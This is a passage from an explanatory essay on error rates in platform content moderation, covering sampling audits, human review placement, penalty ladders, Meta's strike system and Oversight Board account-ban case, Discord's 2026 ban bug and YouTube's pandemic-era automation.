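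Errors can also cluster in time. On 17 October 2026, Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of its national day of action. Wallace reports that Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, and the next day blamed an AI tool that had been reading profiles and posts in intense bursts. If the first explanation was even partly right, the account was at greatest risk of suspension on the day the coalition most needed it.

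Because false flags cluster, a platform's daily average can hide large spikes. In the invented example, an average of 100 false flags a day could mean 100 every day, or none for most of the year and then 36,500 in an afternoon. Repeated flags are also weaker evidence than they look, since three strikes against an account may all come from the same bad list entry and so reflect a single error.

Clustered errors are much easier to trace than scattered ones because they have a single cause. Once staff find it, they can reverse all of the decisions together, as Discord did when it unbanned everyone affected.

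### Estimating precision from a sample

A platform can estimate how often its bans are right by drawing some at random and having people review each case. If 910 out of 1,000 are right, the estimated precision is 91%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.91 × 0.09 / 1,000), or about 1.8 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 89% and 93%.

Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a similar method for posts. Staff label a sample of removed content in several languages. Sometimes two people label each item and a third settles disagreements. Meta gives the result as a 95% range. It says the measure covers most but not all of its enforcement actions, and that staff sometimes make labeling mistakes.

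Finding no errors in a sample does not prove that there are none. If the true error rate is e, then n random decisions will contain no errors with probability (1 − e)^n. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for e gives approximately 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call it very accurate for large samples of independent trials.

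An audit that finds zero errors in 3,000 bans is compatible with an error rate as high as about 0.1%. If the platform closes a million accounts, that rate would mean about 1,000 wrongful bans. To lower the limit to ten in a million, the auditors would have to check 300,000 bans and find no errors.

The sample also has to be drawn at random from the whole period, because decisions that all come from one week or one language may not be independent. An audit of Discord's bans that ended on a Friday would have missed everything that went wrong that weekend. To learn how often its bans are wrong, a platform has to sample bans separately from other penalties. If only 1% of its penalties are bans, a random sample of 3,000 penalties will contain about 30 bans, and even if all 30 are right, nearly 10% of all bans could be wrong.

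Finally, the people who check the sample can share the system's mistakes. Meta's banks hold images that human reviewers have judged to break the rules, so a reviewer may well have made that judgment about the Colombian cartoon, and another with the same training might agree. If reviewers are wrong about one case in 100, they can't reliably measure an error rate of one in 1,000.

### Masnick's impossibility theorem

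If errors are certain, it may be unreasonable to complain about them. The technology journalist Mike Masnick, in *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem* (2019), argued that moderation at scale is "impossible to do well" and will always frustrate large numbers of people. The name is a play on the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no voting system is perfect, although Masnick doesn't offer a formal proof. He gives three reasons:

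1. People who post something think it belongs there, so they will usually object when a platform removes it. Removing nothing is no answer, because spam and abuse soon take over.
2. Moderation requires judgement. When Masnick's group gave eight cases to a conference of moderation specialists, the room didn't agree unanimously on any of them.
3. Even very accurate systems make many mistakes at scale. People were uploading 350 million photos a day to Facebook, and a system that got 99.9% of them right would still get 350,000 wrong every day.

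His illustrative figure turned out to be fairly realistic. Nightingale reported in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* that Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or roughly 570,000 a day across both platforms and all types of content.

Masnick is right that the number of mistakes will be large. But the first two reasons apply to small forums too, and the third is only about that number. It doesn't determine how serious the mistakes must be, how long they must last or whether the victims must go without an answer. Masnick writes that companies can do better and that he isn't arguing for giving up.

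A commenter on the forum Tildes replied that legal systems also apply general rules to individual cases, and that they work at scale because they have good ways to correct their mistakes. But courts spend hours or days on a case, and no platform can do that for every deleted comment. The comparison works much better for severe penalties, because they are rarer and courts also save their most careful procedures for them.

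Gillespie (2020), in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, questions platforms' claim that their size makes automation necessary. Even if they could automate moderation effectively, he writes, it isn't clear that they should. One alternative is to have smaller platforms. Douek doubts that this would solve the problem, because people would post just as much and somebody would still have to moderate it. She is probably right that the total number of errors wouldn't fall, but each error could do less harm. A bad list entry would reach fewer people, unless the platforms all shared the same list, and a banned user would lose a smaller part of their life online.

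### Judging a system by its error rates

Douek starts from the same facts as Masnick and draws a more practical conclusion. Lawyers traditionally treat each dispute about speech as a separate case with a right answer, but platforms have to make the important decisions in advance, when they write the rules and build the tools. Those decisions apply to everybody at once, so Douek thinks the public should ask which error rates are reasonable and which kind of error a platform ought to prefer. Platforms would then have to be much more open about how often they are wrong.

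Legal systems also make this choice. Douek points out that none guarantees an accurate decision, and that burdens of proof distribute the mistakes. American free speech law strongly favors leaving harmful speech alone, because it treats wrongful censorship as the worse error. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, platforms favored removal instead. They knew they would make more mistakes than usual, but thought that moderating badly would do less harm than not moderating.

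Mike Ananny's essay *Probably Speech, Maybe Free*, which Douek draws on, shows how much the process depends on chance. Whether an account is banned may depend on whether enough users happened to report it within a certain period, or on which contractor saw the report.

In an interview on Tech Policy Press' *The Sunday Show*, Douek said that a later paper grew out of her frustration with endless stories about individual posts. The legal scholar Kate Klonick replied to that paper in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023). She notes that the "standard picture" of moderation that Douek calls outdated was only about five years old, and her title suggests she thinks Douek's contrast with that picture relies on a straw man.

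The Colombian cartoon case supports both sides. Restoring one man's post would have done nothing for the other people who had shared the cartoon, so Meta needed to fix the bank, as Douek would expect. But Meta did so only after the Board chose to examine a single post, even though more than 200 appeals had already succeeded. Individual cases are worth arguing about partly because they expose faults that nobody has thought to measure.

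### Whether a low error rate excuses a severe error

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, each of which deletes a joke and does one unit of harm. New software makes 870 mistakes, matching the 13% improvement that Meta claims for its language models. But ten of those mistakes each close a business account and do 100 units of harm, while the other 860 delete jokes. The software therefore does 1,860 units of harm, almost twice as much as the reviewers, despite making fewer mistakes.

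Wallace cites a Financial Times report that by June 2026 language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, and that Meta wanted to automate at least 90% of reviews for some types of violation by the end of the year. Some employees warned that the change was happening too fast and with too little oversight.

A low error rate is still a good reason to run a system. If platforms could ban people only when there was no chance of a mistake, they could never ban anyone, and children and scam victims would suffer. This justifies the threshold, but it doesn't justify how platforms treat people banned by mistake. Those people are harmed so that everyone else can be protected, and the cost rule can't account for this because it adds up harm without regard to who suffers it.

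Rare errors should also be cheaper to correct. The better system in the invented example produces 1,000 flags a day, of which 100 are wrong. Staff would have to review all 1,000 to find those 100. At an hour per flag, that would take 125 people working eight hours a day, which a company that handles a billion photographs a day can surely afford. The worse system would produce 10,900 flags a day and require more than 1,300 people. A platform with a lower error rate therefore has a weaker claim that it can't afford to review the cases in which somebody might lose everything.

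Meta acts against hundreds of millions of fake accounts every quarter, too many to spend an hour on each, but a platform could reserve the slower procedure for accounts with years of ordinary use. Douek also wants the safeguards to depend on the penalty: she would accept weak ones when a platform only attaches an information link to a post, but asks for robust ones when it removes a person entirely.

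## Where to put human review

A platform can have a person check a flag before it imposes a penalty, during a temporary hold, after the penalty, or only if the user appeals. Large platforms use a mix of these approaches. YouTube says that in most cases its software sends a suspicious video to a trained reviewer before anything happens to it. When the software scores a violation as very likely, it can act alone, and a person sees the case only if the uploader appeals. YouTube also lets software remove spam and new copies of videos that staff have already judged.

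This saves a lot of work, but the software's score then determines which cases get human review. If the software mistakenly gives a case a high score, the penalty is applied without that review.

### Comparing the four positions

In the earlier invented example, the better system produced 1,000 flags a day, of which 100 were wrong. If each flag took an hour to review, 125 people could review all 1,000. Suppose each flag also waits two days in a queue.

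If review comes before the penalty, no innocent person loses anything. But the 900 abusive photographs flagged each day stay up for two more days, so about 1,800 are available at any time. A two-day delay may be tolerable for an insult in an old comment thread, but not for a live broadcast of a killing.

A platform can reduce this harm by having reviewers start with flagged content whose audience is growing. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*, as of March 2025, counted about 9.5 million videos removed in a quarter. Some 55% had no views when removed, and another 25% had ten or fewer. Only 1.3%, or about 120,000 videos, had passed 10,000 views. View counts were low partly because software acted quickly, but they suggest that most flagged videos could wait a while if reviewers worked in that order.

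With a temporary hold, the platform hides the item or limits the account at once and decides later. This stops the abuse, but about 200 innocent users are under restriction at any time. Losing the ability to upload for two days hurts them less than losing the whole account, including their messages. The platform can also use the time to ask the user for an explanation. A hold needs a deadline, because if the queue grows to three months, the hold is effectively a ban. Even a short hold can come at a critical time, as it did for No Kings on its day of protest.

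Review after the penalty takes just as many staff, and the same 200 innocent people have to wait without their accounts. By the time a reviewer reverses the decision, a customer may have gone elsewhere or the platform may have sent a report to the police. Reviewing afterwards makes most sense for penalties that are easy to undo, and for spam networks, where a delay of hours lets thousands of messages through.

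Human review at the appeal stage takes the fewest staff. If 40 of the 100 innocent users and 60 of the 900 guilty ones appeal each day, about 13 people can handle the work, but the other 60 innocent users permanently lose their accounts. Some never see the notice, and others assume that nobody will read their appeal. An appeal includes the user's explanation of what the picture shows and why it exists, which reviewers at the other three positions often lack. That explanation helps only if somebody considers it, and Meta has handed many of its reviews to language models.

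| When a person reviews | Delay | Staff | Harm while waiting | Errors that review can catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | Two days before any action | 125 | About 1,800 abusive photographs stay up | Any wrong flag, before it hurts the user |
| During a hold | None for the hold, two days for the decision | 125 | About 200 innocent users under restriction | Any wrong flag, with the user's explanation if staff ask for it |
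| After the penalty | None for the penalty, two days for a correction | 125 | About 200 innocent users without accounts | Any wrong flag, though some damage is permanent |
| Only on appeal | None for the penalty; a correction waits for the user to appeal | About 13 | Innocent users stay banned until they win, and 60 a day never appeal | Only wrong flags that users contest |

### How many reviewers it would take

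Copyright claims on YouTube show why human review of every automated decision is impractical. The Content ID system processed 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Reviewing each claim for one minute would take about 42 million hours. If a full-time employee works roughly 1,800 hours a year, YouTube would need about 23,000 reviewers for these claims alone. In 2020, its entire content-filtering team had about 10,000 people, according to a Financial Times report quoted in *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020).

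One minute is also optimistic. It might be enough to hear that two recordings are the same, but not to find out whether the uploader has a licence. At five minutes per claim, the number of reviewers rises to about 116,000.

But most of these claims have fairly mild consequences. In over 90% of cases, rightsholders left the video up and took the advertising revenue. Reviewing only the remaining claims, fewer than 250 million, for one minute each would take at most 2,300 people. Spending ten minutes on each of the 12.8 million claims that uploaders disputed would take about 1,200 people.

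The sum changes even more for the most severe penalty. In the quarter covered by the Google figures, YouTube closed 4,822,176 channels, 4,205,200 of them for spam, scams or misleading content. That leaves about 617,000 closures for everything else. If every quarter were like that one, the work would look like this:

| What staff review | Cases a year | Time per case | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
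| Every Content ID claim | 2.5 billion | 1 minute | 23,000 |
| Disputed Content ID claims | 12.8 million | 10 minutes | 1,200 |
| Every channel closure | 19.3 million | 10 minutes | 1,800 |
| Channel closures for reasons other than spam | 2.5 million | 1 hour | 1,400 |

Spending an hour on every non-spam channel closure would take fewer reviewers than spending ten minutes on every closure. But a real person whom the software mistakes for a spammer loses as much as anyone else, so long-established channels should get the hour-long review whatever the reason for the closure, and staff could check a random sample of the other spam cases.

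Closing a channel also deletes its videos. In the same quarter, closures took down 54 million videos, nearly six times as many as YouTube removed one by one. A reviewer who prevents a wrongful closure can therefore save every video on the channel instead of just one.

### What happened when YouTube sent its reviewers home

YouTube lost much of its capacity for human review in March 2020, when it closed moderation offices because of the pandemic. It could remove only as many videos as its remaining staff could check, or let software remove more without review. *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that YouTube chose the software, knowing that it would also remove some videos that broke no rules. The company accepted even lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. The removed videos included harmless dares and challenges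 that the software treated as dangerous to children.

Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020) gives the counts for the first half of 2020. An earlier Tubefilter report covers the end of 2019, and Google's *Appeals* covers a later quarter for comparison.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Reinstated per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
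| October to December 2019 | 5.9 million | 109,000 | 24,000 | 22 |
| January to March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 41,000 | 25 |
| April to June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50 |
| Later quarter, current in March 2025 | 9.5 million | 482,000 | 72,000 | 15 |

Removals nearly doubled in the spring of 2020, and reinstatements roughly quadrupled. YouTube had expected this and moved extra staff to appeals.

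Appeals were a poor substitute for the missing reviewers. YouTube wrote that its staff normally cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter. Appeals restored only 161,000 videos, though the two numbers aren't strictly comparable because many of the flags that staff cleared had scores too low for automatic removal. Removals rose by 5.3 million from one quarter to the next, while reinstatements rose by only 120,000. If one in ten of the extra removals was a mistake, more than 400,000 videos that a reviewer might have cleared stayed down.

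YouTube protected uploaders from the heavier consequences by issuing no strikes for videos that software had removed without review, unless it had "very high confidence" in the decision. The number of channels removed stayed at about two million a quarter, which fits with that policy but doesn't prove that it worked, because so many channels are closed for spam. It is still a good idea to let software take down a video at once but require human review before the removal counts against the account.

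Facebook also sent reviewers home. Tubefilter cites a report by Protocol that Facebook's removals for child sexual abuse fell by almost half and those for suicide-related content by 79%. Whether Facebook chose this or ran out of people, the drop shows how much harmful content can stay up when a system can't act without reviewers.

By September 2020, YouTube was bringing back more of its reviewers. Tubefilter reported that Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, described the software as less precise than people. Detection has improved greatly since then, so the 2020 error rates are a poor guide to today's systems. But users still have to start appeals themselves, however good the software is.

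### The Discord bans of 2026

When Discord's software finds that an upload resembles known harmful material, it is supposed to pause the account's uploads while an employee reviews the flag. From May to July 2026, a bug caused it to ban accounts instead.

The company explained what had happened in a thread on X, which the forum user donn (2026) copied in full in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*. By Discord's account, each case went like this:

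1. A user uploaded a harmless image, and the software wrongly matched it to harmful material.
2. The bug banned the account instead of pausing its uploads.
3. A member of the Trust & Safety team reviewed the image and cleared the account.
4. The same bug kept the clearance from lifting the ban, so "it just stayed in place."

Discord wrongly banned about 8,200 accounts between May and the start of July, and 200 more over the following weekend. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) dates Discord's public acknowledgement to 7 July. By then users had been complaining for a week or so about bans over grid-like pictures. Dellinger reports that one of them said Discord had permanently suspended their account over alleged child sexual abuse material after a Minecraft screenshot. The false accusation was probably as bad for that user as losing the account.

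LevelUp's *Discord Unknowingly Banned Thousands of Users for Weeks* (2026) states that the bug bypassed human review. But according to Discord, reviewers made the right decisions and those decisions had no effect. If so, more reviewers or better-trained ones would not have helped. Discord also wrote that an employee always reviews flagged content "before any action is taken". This was inaccurate even for the system as designed, because it paused uploads before the review.

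A daily count of accounts that staff had cleared but that were still banned would have exposed Discord's bug within a day or two, because that count should have been zero. Discord's description of the bug implies that its systems held thousands of such accounts, with more than a hundred added on an average day. Discord admitted that it should have caught the problem sooner.

Discord also had some warning. An in-game announcement for Marvel Rivals had earlier set off Discord's child-safety filters and led to a wave of false permanent bans. Discord gave those users three months of Nitro, its paid service, according to Tech Issues Today's *Discord apologizes for mass bans, offers Nitro as compensation*. The July thread mentioned no compensation.

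Discord said it had unbanned everyone affected by the bug. But Windows Central reported that a community note, a correction added by users of X, contradicted the claim, and LevelUp found people in the comments who said they were still locked out. Outsiders can't tell whether these people lost their accounts for other reasons or Discord's search for affected accounts missed some of them.

### Why a reviewer may add little

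Discord's reviewers seem to have recognised the harmless pictures easily, but often the picture is less obvious and the reviewer is in a hurry. Someone who has to clear 600 flags in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each, including opening the item and recording a decision. *Power Echoes* (2026), a study of bias in moderation, cites earlier research showing that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgement, and that moderators rely too much on the software's suggestions, so their decisions closely match its output.

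Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated result and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it in aviation and monitoring work, where people miss problems the system hasn't flagged and follow its advice when it is wrong. There is also evidence of it in AI-assisted medical diagnosis.

The same report describes a randomised experiment that resembles moderation more closely. Its 2,784 participants checked labels, some of them wrong, that they were told an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable view of AI. They weren't professional moderators deciding on bans, so the size of the effect may differ on a real platform. Still, if a reviewer can confirm a ban with one click but has to write a justification to reject it, the platform should expect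 too many confirmations. It could require the same explanation for both, or a fuller one when the reviewer confirms a severe penalty.

Suppose that in the invented example, reviewers who work independently catch 80 of the 100 wrong flags each day, while reviewers who defer to the software catch 30. Deferring to the software would then raise wrongful penalties from 20 a day to 70, yet the platform could truthfully say in both cases that a person reviewed every penalty.

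Deference is also hard to detect from reviewers' results. Someone who confirms every flag without looking will be right 90% of the time if the software's precision is 90%, and 99.9% of the time if its precision is 99.9%. Managers can check for deference by adding harmless items with false flags to the queue and counting how many each reviewer clears.

Hiding the software's label from reviewers might also help. YouTube goes partway by having reviewers check a flagged video against all of its rules, whatever the reason for the flag, which makes them less dependent on the label. But this also gives a falsely flagged video a thorough inspection that most videos never get, and the reviewer may find another violation in it.

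#### Missing context and disagreement

Even an attentive reviewer often has no more context than the software. Human reviewers failed to clear the two fathers whom Google wrongly flagged. YouTube allows some otherwise forbidden material if it has an educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purpose, but a reviewer may not be able to recognise that purpose from a ten-second clip.

More context would help reviewers, such as the account's history, the surrounding conversation or a short explanation from the user, but some of it is private. A reviewer might have to look through a whole family album to judge one photo properly, and many people would object to a stranger doing that even if it saved their account. Asking the owner for an explanation first is less intrusive, although a real abuser can lie.

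Reviewers also disagree with each other. *Venire* (Koshy and Choi, 2024) studies online communities that moderate themselves, where limited resources usually leave each decision to one person. Its system uses past decisions to predict which cases moderators would disagree about, and sends those to a panel. Moderators who tried it resolved difficult cases more confidently, though that doesn't mean their decisions were more accurate. Sending one case in ten to three people instead of one raises the total number of reviews by only 20%.

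A panel like this won't catch mistakes that every moderator would make, because the system predicts no disagreement in those cases. For account closures, a platform could send every case to two people who can't see each other's decisions or the software's score. YouTube already gives appeals to a senior reviewer who didn't make the original decision, though a reviewer who can see that decision is less independent.

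Reviewers also need a range of penalties. If they can only clear a flag or close the account, a reviewer who is fairly sure of a minor violation must either ignore it or punish it far too heavily.

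## Choosing a penalty and how far it reaches

A reviewer or a program can only choose among the penalties the platform has built. In *Content Moderation Remedies* (2021), the American law professor Eric Goldman objects that people usually discuss moderation as a choice between removing something and leaving it up. He describes dozens of other responses that internet services have used, including warning labels and the loss of advertising income. In his view, using more of them would make enforcement more effective and protect free expression.

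### From a label to a permanent ban

These are seven common penalties, roughly from the mildest to the most severe:

| Penalty | What it prevents | What it costs an innocent user | Whether the platform can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on a post | Some readers taking the post at face value | Some of their readers' trust | Yes, but people who saw the label may never see the correction |
| Limited distribution | Most people coming across the post | Audience and income, often without knowing why | Only for the future; the lost views don't come back |
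| Removal of a post | Anyone seeing it on the platform | The post and the discussion under it | Yes, if the platform kept a copy |
| Pause on uploads | New pictures and videos | The ability to share files, sometimes for work | Yes, almost completely if the pause is short |
| Read-only mode | All new posts and comments | The ability to speak, but not access to contacts and files | Yes, apart from missed occasions |
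| Suspension | Any use of the account for a set time | Contact with friends and customers, and access to stored files | Mostly, though customers may have left |
| Termination | Any further use of the account | All of this permanently, and sometimes other accounts too | Only while the platform still has the data |

Which penalty is more severe depends on the user. A shop that depends on new customers may lose more from months of limited distribution than from a one-day suspension. The suspended owner also knows about the penalty and can contest it, while someone whose posts are limited without notice may assume that people have lost interest.

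Even a short suspension can do permanent harm. Instagram suspended the No Kings protest account for 90 minutes. Three days later, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) warned that wrongly removing political speech before an election can cause "an irreversible chill on political participation". They also asked why Meta hadn't put No Kings in its cross-check program, which requires a person to review a decision before Meta penalises certain important accounts. Cross-check might have prevented this mistake, but it only helps accounts that Meta has thought to include.

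If a platform has no penalties between the mildest and the most severe, it will ban people too readily. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an account is running a scam, and staff estimate the harm of each choice in invented units:

| Choice | Harm if the owner is innocent | Harm if it is a scam | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| Read-only mode for a week, then a decision | 5 | 2 | 2.6 |
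| Terminate at once | 100 | 0 | 20 |

If a platform can only terminate an account or do nothing, termination does less expected harm when the probability of a scam is above 67%. If it can also make the account read-only, immediate termination is the better choice only above about 98%. Given the same evidence, a platform without read-only mode would terminate every account between those two probabilities.

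### How strikes add up

Strike systems are supposed to provide intermediate penalties. According to Meta's *Restricting accounts*, a first strike on Facebook usually brings only a warning. From the second to the sixth, the user may temporarily lose specific features, such as posting in groups. The seventh strike blocks all posting and commenting for a day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for seven, and each one from the tenth on for 30 days. If the violations continue, Meta closes the account, but the page doesn't specify how many strikes this takes.

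Meta's strikes expire after a year. For most violations, Meta doesn't issue a strike if the post is more than 90 days old. For more severe violations, the limit is four years. These age limits keep users from getting many strikes at once for old posts when Meta adds a rule or improves a classifier.

Facebook's earlier penalty system swiftly imposed month-long blocks, known to users as "Facebook jail" (Fortune, 2023). In 2023 Meta raised the number of strikes needed for each penalty, partly because civil rights auditors had asked for more proportionate punishment (Meta, *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System*, 2023). Monika Bickert, then Meta's head of content policy, said that explaining a removal prevents repeat violations better than quickly restricting someone's ability to post. She also cited the company's own mistakes as a reason for the change, saying "we know we don't always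 get it right" (quoted by Gizmodo).

A higher threshold protects innocent people well if mistakes are independent. Suppose one strike in ten is wrong. Among people with ten strikes, only about one in 7,000 would have more wrong strikes than right ones. But 65% would have at least one wrong strike, so a platform with a limit of ten would close many accounts too early by its own rules, even though most of those people's strikes were genuine.

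The calculation fails if several strikes come from the same faulty list entry. A platform could guard against both problems by having someone recheck all of an account's strikes before the final strike closes the account. Rechecking ten strikes at three minutes each would take half an hour.

### The Oversight Board's first account case

Meta closes accounts either for accumulated strikes or immediately, for a single violation that it considers egregious, such as posting child sexual exploitation material. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026) examined both routes. It was the Board's first decision on a permanent ban, and Meta had requested it.

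The banned Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face, and a third called her a "whore". Meta did nothing about the threats until the journalist complained to employees she knew. They got the account reviewed, but Meta at first removed only the insult. A second review identified the threats, and Meta then closed the account along with others belonging to the same man, two of which had also targeted her.

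The Board agreed with the ban. It considered the bullseye posts credible threats to shoot the journalist and saw no sign that they were figurative. The man had also kept breaking the rules despite many strikes. The Board concluded that a permanent ban was the least intrusive way to keep her safe, but it criticised almost everything about the system that had produced the ban.

The account was close to its strike limit but hadn't reached it, so Meta used the immediate route. The Board found it hard to tell from Meta's public pages when each route applies. Meta doesn't clearly distinguish "egregious" violations, which can end an account at once, from "severe" ones, which lead to a heavier strike.

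The published thresholds also contradict each other. Meta's *Disabling accounts* says that after five strikes a user may be blocked from posting for 30 days or lose the account. *Restricting accounts* puts the 30-day block at ten strikes. Someone with six strikes can't tell from these pages whether the next violation will lead to a one-day block, a 30-day block or the loss of the account.

Meta counts strikes on Instagram but told the Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend accounts there for breaking the rules. Instead, it stops them from broadcasting live for increasingly long periods. According to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, Meta can also remove an account from recommendations, but the user can still post. Live video is available only to accounts with more than 1,000 followers, and many of those never use it.

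Meta had restricted the banned account ten times, seven of them for 30 days. None of these restrictions stopped the owner from publishing ordinary posts, which is how he threatened the journalist. The Board suggested read-only mode instead, because a penalty that stops someone from posting is more likely to change what they post. This would be a simple improvement, and Facebook's block on posting already works much the same way. SMEX, a digital rights group that had sent the Board its own proposals, also wants Meta to add intermediate penalties on Instagram.

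The Board was less sure how detailed the rules for immediate bans should be. Meta's staff consider factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", which are so broad that two reviewers could reach opposite decisions on the same account. But if the instructions are too rigid, reviewers may apply them mechanically and miss a threat nobody anticipated. The Board asked for a more detailed framework that still leaves room for judgement. It also wanted Meta to be able to impose a long suspension for an egregious violation when there are mitigating circumstances.

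A newer case raises the same problem with much less evidence. In February 2026, Meta closed an Instagram account that had posted nothing except its profile picture, which showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist organisation. The account's name contained a racial slur. According to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), two users reported the account and a human reviewer found the violation. Closing an empty account does its owner very little harm. Closing a 15-year-old account because of one picture would be much riskier. Meta could instead make it read-only until the owner changes or explains the picture.

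#### The principles, the comments and Meta's answer

The June decision made no formal recommendations because it was a pilot, but it set out principles for all social media companies. The companies should publish clear rules on permanent bans, including the thresholds, and tell each user which rule they broke and what part automation played. Banned users should still be able to see the reasons and appeal in writing. The Board also asked companies to report how many accounts they close under each route and to warn each other about accounts that make credible threats of serious violence.

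Publishing thresholds has a drawback, since someone who knows the limit is ten strikes can stop at nine. But Facebook already publishes most of its penalty steps, and a person who stops at nine has still stopped breaking the rules for a while.

More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Many commenters didn't know why Meta had banned them, and many said it had accused them of child sexual exploitation though their accounts contained nothing of the kind. Others said that strangers had taken over their accounts and broken the rules, or that they couldn't download their own files. People who feel wronged are the most likely to comment, so the comments can't show how often Meta is wrong. They are better evidence of what happens after a ban, because hundreds of people from around the world described getting stuck in similar ways.

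*Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, a comment by Skeadas, Ferentinos and other members of the Integrity Institute, described platforms as "faceless bureaucracies" whose unexplained decisions leave users feeling powerless. The journalist's experience fits this description, since she got help only because she knew people at Meta.

Meta welcomed the decision and pointed out that the Board had upheld the ban. It promised to review the Board's proposals and publish initial responses, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. Meta normally has to answer the Board's recommendations within 60 days, but this decision contained no formal recommendations, so the deadline probably didn't apply.

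### How one ban spreads

The ban in the journalist's case covered several of the man's accounts. He had used the largest and at least two others against her, so closing only the largest would have left him free to continue from the rest. To prevent this, Meta's *Account Integrity* policy allows the company to close any account with the same owner as one it has already closed. Meta may also act against accounts with a "close linkage" to a network that breaks the rules, and against new accounts created to get around a ban.

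Banning an owner's other accounts is reasonable if the first ban was right. Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, lost the Instagram accounts of his podcast and of an equipment rental service for queer and trans artists because both were connected to his Facebook account, which Meta had already closed. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Meta's email gave him no specific reason for the Facebook ban. When he followed the link to appeal, he saw a message that Meta was reviewing his documents, although he hadn't sent any. He says Meta had never objected to his posts before.

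A ban that extends to a user's other accounts can also remain after the platform reverses the original decision. In a public comment on the Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), an American user said Meta had suspended their Facebook account after its software flagged an old post for child sexual exploitation. Meta then admitted the mistake and restored the post and the account, but the linked Instagram account stayed closed, and the user could find no way to appeal. The story is unconfirmed, but the fault it describes would be easy to fix. The platform could record when one ban causes another, and when it reverses the first, its software could lift any linked ban that has no other basis.

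The ban on replacement accounts can also keep people from getting support. Some commenters told the Board that they couldn't reach anyone from their old account, so they opened a new one to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that offers human support. Meta then closed some of these new accounts for evading the ban. A platform that forbids replacement accounts needs to give banned people another way to reach support.

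Links other than shared ownership are weaker evidence. Meta's *Disabling accounts* page says the company may also act on signals such as liking or saving forbidden content, or belonging to a group it has removed for severe violations. These signals could help Meta find people who trade abuse material without posting it. But someone can like a post by accident, and a group may change after they join. Some commenters said Meta had banned them for interacting with posts it had allowed.

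Errors also build up along a chain of links. Suppose the software is right about 95% of the links it draws between accounts, and it follows them from a banned account through a second and third to a fourth. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three links are right is about 86%. If the first ban also has a one in ten chance of being a mistake, about 77% of the accounts at the end of such chains are correctly linked to an actual offender.

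In early November 2025, YouTube closed the channel of Enderman, a technology creator with more than 300,000 subscribers, after linking him to a Japanese-language channel with copyright strikes. He said he had nothing to do with that channel. Other creators reported bans over the same supposed link, and many of them blamed AI. YouTube later restored Enderman's channel. It said in general terms that it uses both automated systems and human reviewers, and that it had looked into hundreds of complaints on social media and upheld the vast majority of the terminations. Most of those terminations may have been fair, since spammers complain too, but this doesn't explain how YouTube came to link Enderman to the other channel. Creators can't easily disprove a link if they don't know whether it rests on a shared device, an old login or something else.

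Even when a platform doesn't guess which accounts are linked, a ban can spread because one login may control many services, as happened to the fathers Google wrongly accused. A platform could limit this by penalising only the service where the violation occurred. If the flag concerns a file in photo storage, Google could block uploads and sharing there and leave email working. This would sometimes be too little, such as when an abuser also uses email to contact children, but the platform could then extend the penalty after someone has reviewed the case.

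### Deletion and lost war footage

Many users would rather have their files back than their accounts. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Board member Michael McConnell writes that people can lose their livelihoods, contact with family and their entire photo library. Other people's work can disappear too. The founder of PRAZZLE Arts, an artists' platform run from Hamburg, told Ströbele Romero that the work of thousands was lost when Instagram closed its account. Festivals began to question whether the organisation was stable, and some stopped replying.

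Closing an account and deleting its contents are separate decisions. While the platform keeps the data, it can reverse a mistaken ban almost completely. After deletion, a user who wins an appeal gets back only an empty account. A platform should wait to delete anything until the appeal deadline has passed and any appeal is over.

The loss can also affect people who never used the account. In 2017, YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist videos, and by August it had taken down thousands of videos about the war in Syria. Activists and monitoring groups had uploaded some of them to document attacks. A classifier that examines only the pictures can't distinguish such evidence from a terrorist group's propaganda. YouTube restored some of the videos after protests from groups such as the Syrian Archive, which collects footage of the war.

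Investigators use such videos in serious cases. In August 2017, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, based partly on social media videos that appeared to show him carrying out or ordering killings. For *Video Unavailable* (2020), Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 pieces of online content that it had cited in its own reports and found that 619, or 11%, were gone. Researchers had already found these items and considered them important. Nobody can count the useful videos that software removed before any investigator saw them, and there are probably more of them now that detection is faster.

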